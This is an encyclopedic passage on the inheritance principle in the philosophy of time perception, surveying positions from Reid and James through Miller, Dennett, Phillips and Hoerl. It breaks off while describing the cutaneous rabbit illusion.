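# The inheritance principle: whether an experience lasts as long as what it presents, and what follows for minds run at other speeds

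## What the principle says

The inheritance principle, a thesis in the philosophy of perception, holds that an experience has whatever temporal properties it presents. On this view, if you hear A before B, your experience of A comes before your experience of B, and if you hear a tone as lasting two seconds, your experience lasts two seconds. Philosophers also call the principle mirroring.

Take a listener who hears a two-second tone and, straight after it, a one-second tone. The long tone lasts two seconds, as a stopwatch beside the loudspeaker would confirm. The listener's experience of it also lasts some length of time, since it starts and stops. And the tone seems to the listener to go on for a certain time, which is its presented duration. One would expect these three durations to agree, more or less, but nothing in the definitions forces them to. The tone might sound longer than it is,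 so that its presented duration exceeds its real one, and then it is an open question how long the experience lasts. The inheritance principle answers that question: the experience goes with the presented duration. (What the listener says later, when someone asks for an estimate, is a judgement, and it can be wrong about the tone and the experience alike.)

### Order, relative and absolute inheritance

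In *The Temporal Structure of Experience*, Phillips (2014) defends the principle, which he calls the naïve view: "for any apparently presented temporal property, the corresponding experience itself has that temporal property". This covers every temporal property, but someone could accept it for some properties and reject it for others, so it helps to consider them separately.

Order inheritance applies the inheritance principle only to order. If an experience presents A as coming before B, the experience of A comes before the experience of B, and if it presents them as simultaneous, the experiences of them are simultaneous. Relative inheritance applies the principle to ratios between durations, so if A seems to last twice as long as B, the experience of A lasts twice as long as the experience of B. Absolute inheritance applies it to durations in seconds, so if something seems to last two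 seconds, the experience of it must last two seconds.

If *p* is the presented duration of a tone and *x* is the duration of the experience of it, absolute inheritance requires *x* = *p*. Relative inheritance requires only *x* = *c* × *p*, where *c* is some positive number, such as 1, 0.1 or 50, that is the same for both tones. *c* has to stay fixed only across durations that someone's experience presents in relation to each other, so relative inheritance allows it to differ by any amount between two listeners who never experience each other's tones.

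Suppose the listener hears the long tone as lasting two seconds, the short one as lasting one second, and the long one as coming first. The table gives four ways the experiences themselves might be arranged in time.

| Experience of the long tone | Experience of the short tone | Order inheritance | Relative inheritance | Absolute inheritance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 s, comes first | 1 s, comes second | holds | holds | holds |
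| 0.2 s, comes first | 0.1 s, comes second | holds | holds | fails |
| 1.5 s, comes first | 1.5 s, comes second | holds | fails | fails |
| 2 s, comes second | 1 s, comes first | fails | holds | holds |

The bottom row is far-fetched, but it shows that matching durations do not guarantee matching order. Other authors divide the principle differently. Ying's *Indirect Retentionalism* reports three grades of mirroring from the philosopher Geoffrey Lee, each of which implies the next. Metrical mirroring matches both order and duration. Topological mirroring matches order only. Structural mirroring requires only that distinct stages of what someone perceives have corresponding distinct stages of experience, in any order and of any length. The scale has no separate grade for relative inheritance, which matters a good deal once speeds change.

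Phillips thinks experience doesn't present durations in seconds. On his view, the listener can hear the first tone as longer than the second without hearing either as lasting any particular number of seconds. But he grants that the naïve view implies that anyone who did experience an event as lasting two seconds would have an experience two seconds long. A defender of the principle can therefore accept absolute inheritance and add that it never applies, because no experience presents a duration in seconds. A one-second experience of a two-second tone would refute this defender only if someone also showed that the experience presented the tone as lasting two seconds.

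### Why the question arises for time and not for colour

Hoerl (2026) remarks in *Time Perception* that an experience of something green is not itself green, and the same goes for shape. If time were like colour in this respect, the inheritance principle would simply be a confusion between a representation and what it represents.

Phillips answers that time is the exception. An experience has no colour, but it begins and ends, and comes before some experiences and after others. The tone and the hearing of it both occur in time, so we can ask how their timings compare. He adds that this is an ordinary question about how the temporal structures of two things are in fact related, rather than a puzzle about how experience of time could be possible.

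Someone who has just heard two knocks at the door can understand the question of which experience lasted longer, and will probably have an answer, whereas someone who has just looked at two patches of paint will reject the question of which experience was redder. Here the example of the knocks only needs to show that the question about time makes sense. Phillips also uses cases like it to argue from introspection that the principle is true, an argument his opponents contest.

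One might object that if experiences are events in the brain, they have the colours and shapes of brain tissue, and then time is not special. Phillips replies that he is talking about the properties an experience manifestly has as an experience. Someone who identifies experiences with brain events is proposing that they also have properties that do not show up in experience, such as the greyness of the cortex, whereas the order of two experiences does show up.

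### Ways of misreading it

Phillips's principle ties the timing of experience to how events seem to be timed. He rejects the crudest version of the idea, that experience copies the actual timing of events, because people regularly misperceive the order of events and their relative lengths. If two flashes occur in one order and a viewer sees them in the other, the principle implies that the viewer's experiences come in the order the flashes seemed to have. Ordinary temporal illusions are therefore no evidence against it. For the same reason, experience does not inherit structure too fine for anyone to perceive. If a tone has a gap too short to hear, the tone seems unbroken, and the principle does not require a gap in the experience.

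As Phillips understands it, the principle allows an experience to happen slightly later than the event, since sound takes time to reach the ear and the brain takes time to process it. A constant lag of a tenth of a second would not change order, ratios or durations. Izchak Miller's related principle of 1984 is most naturally read as requiring an experience and its content to fill the same interval, whereas Phillips focuses on whether their structures match.

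The principle also allows inference in only one direction, from what an experience presents to how the experience itself is arranged in time. Someone who watches the hour hand of a clock from three until four has different visual experiences at the end from those at the start, but never sees the hand move. The watcher's experience has changed without presenting any change, which is consistent with the inheritance principle. On a weak reading, William James's remark that a succession of feelings is not in itself a feeling of succession makes the same point. Phillips accepts the remark on that reading, but rejects the stronger claim that no succession of experiences ever amounts to an experience of succession.

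Motion is change of place over time, and the principle applies only to its temporal side. If a viewer sees a ball at the door and then at the window, the principle implies that the experience of the ball at the door comes first. The experience needs no location along the ball's path, just as it needs no colour to present a red ball.

### Models of temporal experience

How much the principle requires depends on what an experience of change is. For Hoerl, the question is whether it is a process that goes on over time or a state that someone is in at a moment. Barry Dainton's Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, *Temporal Consciousness* (2010), sorts the main answers into three models.

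According to the extensional model, an experience of change itself takes time and has shorter experiences as its parts. The listener's experience of the two tones has an earlier part, which is the hearing of the long tone, and a later part, which is the hearing of the short one. This is the natural home of the inheritance principle, and Phillips holds a version of the model. (By his report Dainton puts the length of a single experience of this sort at about half a second, which would make a two-second tone too long to fit inside one. Tones of 200 and 100 milliseconds would do equally well as an example.)

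On the retentional model, a momentary or very brief experience presents a longer stretch of time. As the short tone ends, the listener is in a single state that presents that tone as current and the long tone as just past. The tones seem successive, but the listener's awareness of them is simultaneous, so order inheritance fails. The listener did experience the long tone earlier, but on this model that experience is not part of the state that presents the succession. Duration isn't inherited either, since a state that lasts an instant can present a second or more.

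On the cinematic model, the stream of experience is a series of static snapshots, none of which presents change or duration. In Hoerl's account of the model, people become aware of succession through memory and do not strictly perceive it. The inheritance principle is then trivially true, because no experience presents a temporal property that it could inherit. In 2007 Lee used the similar name "cinematic view" for a different claim, that experience presents temporal features by means of its own temporal structure. That claim is related to the inheritance principle. Phillips agrees that the temporal structure of experience is directly linked to the temporal structure it presents, but explains the link in the opposite direction, holding that the events someone perceives shape the course of the experience.

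Atomism is Lee's own position. *Temporal Experience and the Temporal Structure of Experience* (Lee 2014) argues from how the brain represents time that temporal experiences are "temporally unstructured atoms". An atom need not be instantaneous. It may last as long as the brain process behind it, but it has no shorter experiences as temporal parts. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Temporal Consciousness* place atomism closer to extensionalism than the strictly momentary views are. According to the *Notes*, the remaining difference is that extensionalists use such parts in their explanations, while atomists deny that the parts exist. Atomism directly conflicts with order inheritance and relative inheritance. If the listener has one atom that presents both tones, there is no separate experience of the long tone that could come first or last twice as long. An atom could last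 exactly as long as the stretch it presents, but only by coincidence.

The extensional model and the inheritance principle are separate commitments, though writers in this literature tend to run them together. Viera (2019), in *The Fragmentary Model of Temporal Experience and the Mirroring Constraint*, defines the dispute between extensionalists and atomists as one about mirroring, then argues that both sides are wrong as general theories, because some kinds of temporal experience mirror what they present and others do not. Lee (2013), in the draft paper *Subjective Duration*, distinguishes the claim that a temporal experience has shorter experiences as parts from the claim that those parts correspond to the parts of the scene, and treats matching order and matching duration as stronger claims still. An extensionalist could hold that the experience of the long tone is a real part of the whole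 experience and lasts 1.5 seconds, the same as the experience of the short one. Phillips similarly criticizes the philosopher Rick Grush for taking it as obvious that an extensionalist will want the naïve view. Nor does accepting the principle make someone an extensionalist, since a cinematic theorist can accept it without difficulty. Only someone who accepts it and also holds that people really do experience succession has to say that such experiences are spread out in time, with an earlier part and a later part.

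### Minds at other speeds

A brain cannot run at ten times its usual speed, but a computer simulation of one might. An emulation is a computer simulation of a particular brain, and we assume for the sake of argument that it is conscious. Its speed factor, *k*, is the number of seconds of the original brain's activity that it simulates in one second of clock time, as measured by a clock travelling with the hardware. At *k* = 1 the emulation runs at the same speed as the brain. The three seconds of activity that go with the two tones take 0.3 seconds at *k* = 10 and 30 seconds at *k* = 1/10.

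On the view that subjective time is step-indexed, the time a mind lives through depends on how many computational steps it runs, regardless of how much clock time they take. If *N* steps reproduce one second of the original brain's activity, an emulation that has run *n* steps has lived through *n*/*N* seconds. If it runs at a steady *k* times the brain's speed, this equals *k* times the clock time.

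The inheritance principle alone implies nothing about hardware. Phillips makes no claim about the timing of neural events, though he recognises that some views of how mind and brain are related would imply one. Viera and Lee hold such a view, that an experience takes its duration from the physical process that realises it. On that view, at *k* = 10 the activity behind an experience of a two-second tone takes a fifth of a second, and so does the experience. If the tone still seems to last two seconds, absolute inheritance is false. If it seems shorter, the same steps present different durations depending on how fast the machine runs them.

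## From Reid to Miller: two principles that conflict (1785–1991)

In *Essays on the Intellectual Powers of Man* (1785), Thomas Reid, the Scottish philosopher of common sense, denied that anyone ever perceives motion or any other succession. In a passage that Phillips quotes, Reid argued that the senses and consciousness are "confined to the present point of time". A point of time contains no succession, so neither the senses nor consciousness can have a succession as an object. Motion is a successive change of place, so the senses cannot observe it without the help of memory. On this view, someone who watches a ball roll across the floor sees where the ball is now and remembers where it was.

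This argument needs another premise, because a perception that takes up only an instant might still present more than an instant, as the retentional model holds. The inheritance principle would supply that premise. If whatever presents a succession must itself be successive, and no perception is successive, then no perception presents a succession. Reid never states the principle in this form, and he may have relied on a different thought, that the senses can only reach what exists now. But like any cinematic theorist, he can accept inheritance without changing his view. Anyone who accepts it and thinks of perception as momentary has to deny, as Reid did, that we perceive succession.

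Reid was arguing against John Locke, who had traced the idea of succession to "reflection" on the train of ideas in the mind. Hoerl (2017) reconstructs the objection in *On the view that we cannot perceive movement and change*. If reflection is a kind of inner perception, Locke explains how we notice the order of events by assuming that we notice the order of our own ideas, which needs explaining just as much. Reid concluded that Locke must really have meant remembering. Hoerl calls the account Reid rejected the "mirroring theory". It differs from the inheritance principle because it tries to explain awareness of succession by a match between ideas and events. Reid's objection is to that explanation, and the match could be real even if the explanation fails.

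Reid's own account conflicts with common sense. Most people think they can see the second hand of a clock moving, whereas they can only tell that the hour hand has moved. If Reid is right, they can only tell that the second hand has moved, too. He accepted that common sense is mistaken here, and blamed our loose habit of calling a whole interval "present", as when we speak of the present hour.

Hoerl also finds a tension in Reid's premises. Later in the same chapter Reid argues that ideas without duration, with no intervals between them, could never add up to a duration, however many there were. The same goes for perceptions. Either they last for some time, in which case they are not confined to a point, or there are gaps between them, which is not how watching a ball seems. (A modern reader might reply that a continuum of points has length although no single point does. But in a continuum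 no point comes next after another, so it would be an odd sort of train.)

### Helmholtz, James and Volkmann

The German physicist and physiologist Hermann von Helmholtz held that perceptions can correspond to outer reality only in their time relations. In his view, our experiences of light and sound are only symbols of the waves that cause them. But events and perceptions both take place in time, so the time relations of perceptions can be "a true copy" of the time relations of events. Helmholtz lists simultaneity, succession and their regular return. This is mostly order inheritance, though regular return also involves equal intervals, which adds a little relative inheritance.

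Helmholtz's example was a thunderstorm. The sensation of thunder follows the sensation of lightning, just as the disturbance of the air reaches the observer later than the light does. The discharge produces light and sound at practically the same time, so the sensations copy the order in which the two arrive. The inheritance principle fits the case more neatly because it concerns only the order in which the thunder and lightning seem to occur. Phillips nevertheless counts Helmholtz as the most notable advocate of the naïve view.

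In *The Principles of Psychology* (1890), William James admitted to "an almost instinctive impulse" to turn Helmholtz's remark into a complete theory of how we know time. On this theory, outer events stamp their order on the brain, the brain's changes produce mental states in the same order, and the mind, in feeling its own states, feels their order and so knows the order of the events. James called this "unfortunately too crude". He was willing to grant, for the sake of argument, that the order is copied from events to brain to mental states. But he objected to the last step, because "a succession of feelings, in and of itself, is not a feeling of succession". This objection is close to Reid's complaint about Locke, and it leaves open whether the feelings in fact come in the order that the events seem to have.

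James then quoted the psychologist Wilhelm Volkmann, who went further. Volkmann argued that if idea B follows idea A, consciousness has merely exchanged one for the other. Neither idea contains the fact that B came after A, and we have not supposed a third idea that could. So if we are to represent A and B as successive, "they must be simultaneously represented". But this doesn't follow, because A and B together might contain the succession even if neither does alone, just as two notes in a melody make up an interval although neither note is an interval. To reach his conclusion, Volkmann must also assume that whatever we are aware of, we are aware of at a single moment.

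James made that assumption, and his positive theory does conflict with inheritance. He proposed that brain processes fade gradually, so that traces of the last few seconds overlap at any moment, and that the amount of overlap determines how much time seems to have passed. He imagined God creating a man with such half-faded processes already in his brain. The man would feel, at the first instant of his life, that he had already existed for a little while, so his experience would present a duration longer than its own.

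James also asked what would happen if someone began to notice ten stages of a process where they used to notice one, while their brain traces faded ten times as fast. He thought the stretch of time they were directly aware of might feel as long as it does now, even though it would no longer include nine tenths of the events it now holds. James therefore already allowed that felt length could depend on the rate of brain processes, so that stretches of different length in seconds could feel equally long.

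### Three arguments behind one slogan

Philosophers have repeated James's slogan so often that it can be mistaken for an argument. Hoerl (2013), in *A Succession of Feelings, in and of Itself*, collects versions of it from 1834 to 2008 and finds that they do not all make the same claim. Some writers qualify it, as James did with "in and of itself", and deny that a succession of experiences is always an experience of succession. Others leave out the qualification, and on Hoerl's reading they deny that an experience of succession takes the form of a succession of experiences.

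The qualified slogan is the weak reading of James's remark, and a defender of inheritance can accept it. Hoerl takes the unqualified slogan as a claim about explanation, though it seems to contradict order inheritance. On his reading, experiencing different things in turn is not the reason we can experience succession. Someone could accept that and still think the experiences do come in the matching order.

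Hoerl then separates three arguments that philosophers might have in mind when they use the slogan. The individuation argument goes back to C. D. Broad and Bertrand Russell in the 1920s, and it starts from the hands of a clock. A single experience can only span a short time, which Broad and Russell called the specious present. If that span is one second, the second hand turns through six degrees within one experience, and we can easily tell its starting position from its final one. The hour hand turns through only 1/120 of a degree, which is too little for us to see. We see it in different places only across separate experiences, so we have a succession of experiences without an experience of succession.

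The philosopher Delia Graff Fara objected that this explanation would make the second hand look still as well. The hour hand looks still over twenty seconds, supposedly because a movement of 1/6 of a degree is too small to see. But the second hand moves no further than that in 1/36 of a second, so it should look still throughout every such interval, and a minute is made up entirely of such intervals. Hoerl, following Phillips, replies that whether we see the hand move depends on how far it travels within the whole span of one experience. We have the full second in which to make out the movement, even if we could not make it out in 1/36 of a second.

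This seems a good reply, and the individuation argument gives James's slogan a clear and true sense. But the argument doesn't threaten inheritance, because it limits how long a stretch of time one experience can cover and leaves open whether the experience lasts that long or represents the whole stretch at a single moment.

According to the unity argument, hearing *do* and then hearing *re* is not enough for hearing *do* followed by *re*, because the two hearings must also be unified. Michael Tye argues that if this unity were a relation between separate experiences, uniting them would take a further, higher-order experience. He thinks that proposal is hopeless, partly because it could lead to a regress. He concludes that there is only one experience, which represents both notes and their order. He even thinks that a person has just one experience between waking and falling asleep. If he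 is right, no separate hearing of *do* comes before the hearing of *re*, and order inheritance fails.

Only this one of the three arguments would seriously threaten the extensional model, but Hoerl finds it circular. An extensionalist can answer that the hearings belong together because they are successive parts of one longer experience, and that no further experience has to unite them. Tye's demand for a further experience would persuade only someone who already thinks of experiences as representations. Barry Dainton, himself an extensionalist, tries to supply a uniting relation, which he calls co-consciousness, and lets neighbouring experiences overlap so that *do-re* and *re-mi* share the hearing of *re*. Hoerl thinks Dainton would do better to reject Tye's demand.

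The causal argument starts from the observation that hearing *do* must make some difference to what comes after, or the listener would hear *re* as if nothing had preceded it. Its supporters, who sometimes cite akinetopsia (the loss, through brain damage, of the ability to see certain kinds of motion), infer that hearing *do* changes how the later experience represents things. But the difference could equally be that hearing *re* continues the same extended experience instead of beginning a new one. And since causes come before their effects, the argument depends on the hearing of *do* having come first, as order inheritance requires.

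So none of the three refutes the inheritance principle, but this does not establish it either. Hoerl acknowledges that he has offered no argument against the rival view, which he calls intentionalism and which includes the retentional model. He suspects that the choice between the views depends on what perception is in general. If perceiving means representing how things are, an experience can represent a past note as easily as a present one. If it is a relation to the things perceived, *do* is no longer there to stand in that relation once *re* has begun, so the listener has to be aware of the notes in turn. Hoerl warns extensionalists against adding that experience represents succession by resembling it, which would bring back the explanation Reid had criticised in Locke.

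### Miller's two principles

In a 1984 book on Edmund Husserl, the founder of phenomenology, Izchak Miller set out two principles that he thought had guided philosophers in this area, often without their saying so. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes both. Miller distinguishes an act of awareness from its content, which is what the act presents.

According to the principle of presentational concurrence, the duration of a content is, in Miller's words, "concurrent with the duration of the act of presenting it", and he specifies that the two occupy the same interval. If a red traffic light appears to you from one moment until another, your awareness of it starts and ends at those moments too. When the light turns green, your awareness changes with it.

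The principle of simultaneous awareness, which generalizes Volkmann's demand, holds in Miller's words that "an awareness of succession derives from simultaneous features of the structure of that awareness". To be aware of two tones as successive, someone must be aware of both at once. A succession of awarenesses, however close together, therefore cannot by itself explain an awareness of succession. Phillips's shorter version is that anyone who is aware of a succession or a duration is aware of it at some one moment.

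The two principles cannot both be true if we perceive succession, though each can look reasonable alone. Two short tones show the conflict. Suppose tone A lasts from 0 to 200 milliseconds and tone B from 250 to 350, and ignore for now the time that sound and nerve signals take to travel.

1. The listener perceives A and B as successive, so that both tones figure in what the listener's experience presents.
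2. By presentational concurrence, the act of presenting A runs from 0 to 200 milliseconds, and the act of presenting B from 250 to 350.
3. These intervals have no moment in common, so at no moment does the listener's experience present both tones.
4. By simultaneous awareness, at some moment it does present both.

The last two lines contradict each other. A single act lasting the full 350 milliseconds, with both tones before the mind throughout, would not solve the problem. It would satisfy simultaneous awareness and have the right total length, but it would present A for 350 milliseconds when A lasts only 200. Restoring the delay doesn't help either. If every act happens 100 milliseconds late, the acts run from 100 to 300 and from 350 to 450, so they still don't overlap. Strict concurrence now fails, since acts and contents no longer fill the same intervals, but order inheritance holds and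 the contradiction remains. So a defender of order inheritance who thinks that we perceive succession has to reject simultaneous awareness, even if they require only that acts and contents match in structure.

The extensional model drops simultaneous awareness. William Stern had already done so in 1897, as Phillips recounts in *The significance of temporal experience*. Stern called the requirement a dogma and held that mental events spread over a stretch of time can form one act of consciousness. The retentional model, as philosophers usually understand it, keeps simultaneous awareness but drops concurrence, since a momentary act presents both tones. The cinematic model keeps both principles, because its supporters deny that the listener perceives the succession. In Reid's version, the listener hears B while remembering A. This satisfies simultaneous awareness in a sense, but concurrence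 does not apply to A because the senses present only B.

Retentional theorists may not need the principle of simultaneous awareness. Hoerl thinks it misdescribes even the view of Husserl, who wrote that it makes no sense to call the retention of a past note simultaneous with the present one. On this reading, features of what an experience represents explain awareness of succession, and those features do not occur at any particular time. Hoerl also agrees with the philosopher Shaun Gallagher that Miller sometimes confuses the principle with a separate claim, that acts of awareness can be instantaneous. A retentional theorist could therefore reject both of Miller's principles.

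Phillips (2008), in *Perceiving Temporal Properties*, examines why someone would accept simultaneous awareness, using the example of a piano playing C, E and G in quick succession. A listener who hears the G after the other two notes has a different experience from one who hears a G after silence. The simplest explanation is that the first listener has just heard a C and an E. Husserl would reply that someone could conceivably hear all three notes, in the same order and at the same speed, without any experience of succession. If that is possible, having heard the earlier notes cannot fully explain the difference, and something about the listener at the moment of the G must also contribute.

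Phillips points out that this supports only a weak form of the principle. It shows at most that the past is not enough by itself, whereas James and Husserl seem to have meant that the past has no place in the explanation. They would need something more like Russell's suggestion that the world could have come into existence five minutes ago, exactly as it then was, and our present mental lives would be the same either way. The contradiction over the two tones also requires more than the weak form. If the earlier hearing of A can be part of what makes the listener aware of the succession now, A does not have to be before the mind again while B sounds. Phillips goes on to reject simultaneous awareness.

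### Foster on duration

Most of this argument was about order, but John Foster, a British philosopher and an early extensionalist, treated duration the same way. In 1982, as Phillips quotes him, he held that duration and change through time seem to be presented as immediately as the spread of colour through space. In 1991 he concluded that experience itself extends over a period of real time in a way that exactly matches the period it presents. This is the strongest early statement of inheritance for duration. Helmholtz had mentioned only simultaneity, succession and their regular return, so his account would allow a listener's experiences to last a tenth as long as what they presented, provided they came in the right order. If "exactly" covers length as well as order, Foster's claim amounts to absolute inheritance.

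Foster was talking about sense-data, though, not events in the world. A sense-datum is a mental item that someone is directly aware of in perception, and philosophers who believe in sense-data usually hold that they have just the properties they appear to have. Hoerl notes that Foster defended a kind of idealism inspired by Berkeley, on which the objects of awareness are mental. Exact matching is much easier to believe on such a view. No sound has to travel from a sense-datum to the ear, and a sense-datum that seems to last two seconds does last two seconds. If it also exists only while someone is aware of it, the awareness must last two seconds as well. A tone from a loudspeaker, by contrast, can seem longer than it is and would go on sounding in an empty room. So someone who thinks that we hear the tone itself needs another reason to believe that the experience lasts as long as the tone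 seems to.

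## The inheritance principle and the dispute over order (1991–2014)

In *Consciousness Explained* (1991), the philosopher Daniel Dennett argued that the brain does not have to use the order of its own activity to represent the order of events. Someone might seem to see a flash and then hear a bang even if their brain represented the bang first. In Dennett's view, anyone who thinks this impossible has confused the time represented with the time of representing. This became the best-known argument against order inheritance, and for years hardly anyone resisted it. Dennett and the neurologist Marcel Kinsbourne repeated it in a 1992 paper, *Time and the Observer*, which drew twenty-eight commentaries. According to Phillips, only one commentator questioned whether the two times could differ.

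### Time represented and time of representing

Dennett and Kinsbourne illustrate the distinction with mail in the British Empire. Suppose diplomats in Belgium sign a peace treaty on day 1, and on day 15 British troops who have not heard the news fight a needless battle at New Orleans. A commander in Calcutta hears about the battle on day 35 and about the treaty on day 40. If he went by the order of arrival, he would think the battle came first. But the letters are dated, so he can work out the real order, and it doesn't matter which reached him first as long as he has both before he needs to act.

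The brain can't date its signals like this. Dennett and Kinsbourne suggest that it compares their contents instead, much as a film editor can slide a soundtrack back and forth until it fits the pictures. The brain could work out that A came before B without processing A first, and afterwards it would need to keep only the result. It would not have to replay A and then B for an inner viewer, because there is no inner viewer. Similarly, the phrase "B after A" mentions B first but represents A as the earlier event.

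The philosopher Hugh Mellor had argued the opposite in 1981, holding that to see one event precede another, you must see the earlier one first, because seeing it has to affect how you see the later one. Dennett and Kinsbourne accept that timing matters when perception begins. A spot moving left across a cinema screen may differ from a spot moving right only in the order of the frames, so some part of the visual system has to get that order right. But once that part has detected the direction of movement, it can pass this on at any speed to any part of the brain. As evidence they cite experiments that Robert Efron reported in 1973. Efron's subjects could tell apart sounds, flashes and vibrations that differed only in the order of two components, even when the components came too close together for the subjects to say which was first. So the brain can detect and use an order that the person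 can't report.

All this makes it plausible that the brain can represent events in a different order from the one they seem to have, but it doesn't yet follow that experiences can come in a different order. Phillips's principle is not about neural timing, so this argument refutes it only if an experience of a flash occurs when the brain represents the flash. Many philosophers would accept that, but Dennett and Kinsbourne can't. On their Multiple Drafts model, the brain settles different contents at different times and places and keeps revising them, and the time at which it settles a content does not mark when the person becomes aware of it. They also deny that there is a single, definitive stream of consciousness. So they seem to hold that, within a few hundred milliseconds, there may be no fact about whether the experience of the flash or that of the bang came first.

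That would also count against order inheritance, because experiences with no definite order can't share the order of the flash and the bang. But this claim is more radical, and the postal example does little to support it, since the letters reach Calcutta on definite days.

### The charge of confusing vehicle and content

In 2007 Lee used Dennett's distinction between the vehicle of a representation and its content to criticize the view that experience presents temporal features by means of its own temporal layout. The vehicle is whatever does the representing, such as ink on a page or a pattern of activity in the brain, and the content is what it represents. Lee thought that this view confused the two, and that most philosophers would find it "prima facie very dubious".

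Phillips replies that there is no confusion, because his own view and the one Lee attacked both explicitly relate one temporal structure to another. This seems right. Someone would make the mistake Lee describes if they inferred that an experience of a long tone must be long simply because the tone is, but not if they gave a separate argument for the match. They do need that argument, because Phillips himself grants that Dennett's alternative is logically coherent, and criticises the philosopher Rebecca Roache for calling it contradictory.

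He also thinks Dennett's comparisons make the alternative look more likely than it is. Dennett often compares experience with novels, letters and pictures. Phillips objects that these have no temporal structure of their own, so they can't show how something with one would represent time. He prefers the comparison with film, where the order of the pictures within a scene normally matches the order of the events they depict. (Phillips says that even a shot of an aeroplane run backwards to take the story back in time strictly depicts an aeroplane flying backwards, so the orders still match.) But speech also takes time, and a speaker who says "B after A" has not mentioned the events in order. Something with a temporal structure can therefore represent order with or without a match, and we would still need to know whether experience is more like a film or a sentence.

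Whether Lee's charge seems fair may also depend on what is supposed to explain what. On the view Lee attacked, you seem to perceive a flash and then a bang because your experience of the flash comes before your experience of the bang. On this view, the layout of your experience in time fixes what it presents, so if someone could swap the two experiences, you would seem to hear the bang first. This is close to the theory that tempted James, and it faces his objection that a succession of feelings is not in itself a feeling of succession.

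Phillips explains the match in the opposite direction. You perceive the flash and then the bang, and your experience unfolds in that order because it consists in perceiving those events. He doesn't use the order of your experiences to explain why you are aware of an order, so James's objection doesn't apply.

Phillips's version has more trouble with illusions. Suppose the bang reaches you slightly before the flash, but you seem to perceive the flash first. Your experience is meant to take its order from the events, but the events do not have the order you seem to perceive. Phillips says that in such cases it is *as if* you were taking in the structure of events, so your experience still matches their apparent order. But his explanation of the match works only when you perceive the events correctly, so in an illusion something else must put your experiences in the apparent order. The view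 that Lee attacked avoids this problem because it explains correct and mistaken perception in the same way. Phillips needs a reason to believe that the match holds in illusions too, and the one he gives comes from introspection.

### The argument from introspection

Many philosophers think that experience is transparent. If you look at the sea and try to attend to your experience of its blueness, all you find is the blue of the sea. On the usual version of this idea, you never attend to the experience itself. According to the *Symposium on Christoph Hoerl's "Experience and Time"*, Phillips and the philosopher Matthew Soteriou think that time needs a different version. They agree that introspection can't separate the timing of your experience from the apparent timing of what you perceive. But they think you can still attend to how your experience unfolds by attending to how events unfold,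 and that the experience seems to unfold along with them.

Phillips (2009), in *Experience and Time*, turns this into an argument with three premises:

1. Experience really does have a temporal structure.
2. Whenever we judge what that structure is, we do it by judging the temporal structure of what we seem to perceive.
3. Anyone who has a certain kind of perceptual experience is in a position to know that they are having that kind of experience, simply because they are having it.

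He concludes that the temporal structure of experience can't systematically differ from that of its objects. If it could, someone might watch a traffic light change from amber to red but have their experience of red before their experience of amber. If the order of their experiences is part of the kind of experience they have, premise 3 implies that they can know that order. But premise 2 implies that they can only go by the apparent order of the lights, so they will judge that their experience of amber came first. They will be wrong and unable to discover this by introspection, which contradicts premise 3.

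In his 2014 paper, Phillips asks readers to consider, the next time they see a traffic light change from amber to red, which experience came first. He also uses the two knocks at the door to ask which experience lasted longer. He predicts that readers will know the answers without difficulty. He argues that if the principle is false, we are alienated from our own experience, because it seems to us to have a temporal structure that it doesn't have.

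Akiko Frischhut argues in *Diachronic Unity and Temporal Transparency* that this argument fails. If it succeeded, introspection alone would rule out a whole group of theories about temporal perception, without any experiments. She defends the coherence of the view that an experience's duration must differ from the apparent duration of what someone experiences. She also explores the possibility that we have no introspective access to how long our experiences last, and suggests that the continuity of consciousness may give this some support.

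Suppose two people watch the traffic light, and one has experiences in the same order as the lights while the other has them in the reverse order. If premise 2 is true, both judge the order of their experiences by the order of the lights, so both will say that the experience of amber came first, and both will find the question easy. Finding the question easy is therefore no evidence about which of them you resemble.

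The argument then depends entirely on premise 3, and an opponent can accept a weaker version of it. They can say that you can know you are having an experience *of* amber followed by red, but that you can't know the order of the experiences themselves in this way. They also don't have to agree that we are systematically mistaken. If introspection only ever gives us information about the lights, that information is correct but doesn't cover the order of our experiences.

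Phillips replies that if people replace a question about their experience with a question about the lights, they should do the same with colour. Asked which of two experiences was redder, they should name the redder patch, but they reject the question. He also objects that philosophers usually argue for transparency from examples like the blue sea and then generalise to time, which they can't do if time is special.

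The contrast with colour is real, but it has a simpler explanation. Everyone knows that experiences are events, which happen at certain times, and hardly anyone thinks that experiences have colours. So we understand the question about order whether or not introspection can answer it. We would also understand the question of which of two parts of our brain had become active first. Phillips could reply that we would have no idea how to answer that question, whereas we answer the one about our experiences with confidence. But we would be just as confident if we were really judging the order of the lights.

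The traffic light also changes too slowly to test the disputed claim. The amber light stays on for a few seconds, so most of your experience of it is over before the red light appears. Dennett and Kinsbourne accept that over intervals this long we can say what someone has and has not yet observed. They think the ordinary assumptions fail only within a few hundred milliseconds. Two knocks can come that close together, but Phillips asks which experience of them lasted longer, not which came first.

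Hoerl also rejects Phillips and Soteriou's version of transparency, though he has defended the extensional model against other objections. *Comments on Christoph Hoerl's "Experience and Time"* (2018) reports that he thinks the usual version applies to time as well, because perceptual experience has no temporal viewpoint. The way a chair looks depends on where you see it from, but the time from which you perceive something doesn't show up in your experience in any similar way. If Hoerl is right, attending to the timing of events does not tell you about the timing of your experience.

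Frischhut's objection therefore seems to succeed against the argument, though the principle may still be true. Phillips is right that it is natural to believe. Even Lee, in *Temporal Experience and the Temporal Structure of Experience*, says that introspection makes mirroring plausible, though he goes on to argue that it is incorrect. He and Dainton disagree about what evidence should count. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Dainton relies on introspection because he thinks we currently have no other access to some features of experience, while Lee thinks the most powerful evidence is about how the brain processes temporal information.

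### The cutaneous rabbit

Central to this debate is an illusion that the psychologists Frank Geldard and Carl Sherrick reported in 1972, which they called the cutaneous rabbit. In the version Phillips describes, the subject receives fifteen taps on the arm, each lasting 2 milliseconds. The first five are at the wrist, the next five are 10 centimetres closer to the elbow, and the last five are another 10 centimetres further on. The gaps between taps must be under 200 milliseconds, and the illusion works best when they are between 40 and 60.

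The taps land at only three places, but subjects feel them travel up the arm in more or less even steps, as if a small animal were hopping. If the experimenters stop after the five taps at the wrist, subjects feel all five there. So the later taps affect where subjects feel the earlier ones. According to Phillips, subjects feel only the first, sixth and last taps in the right place. If the steps are even, the second tap should feel as if it landed about 2 centimetres up from the wrist.

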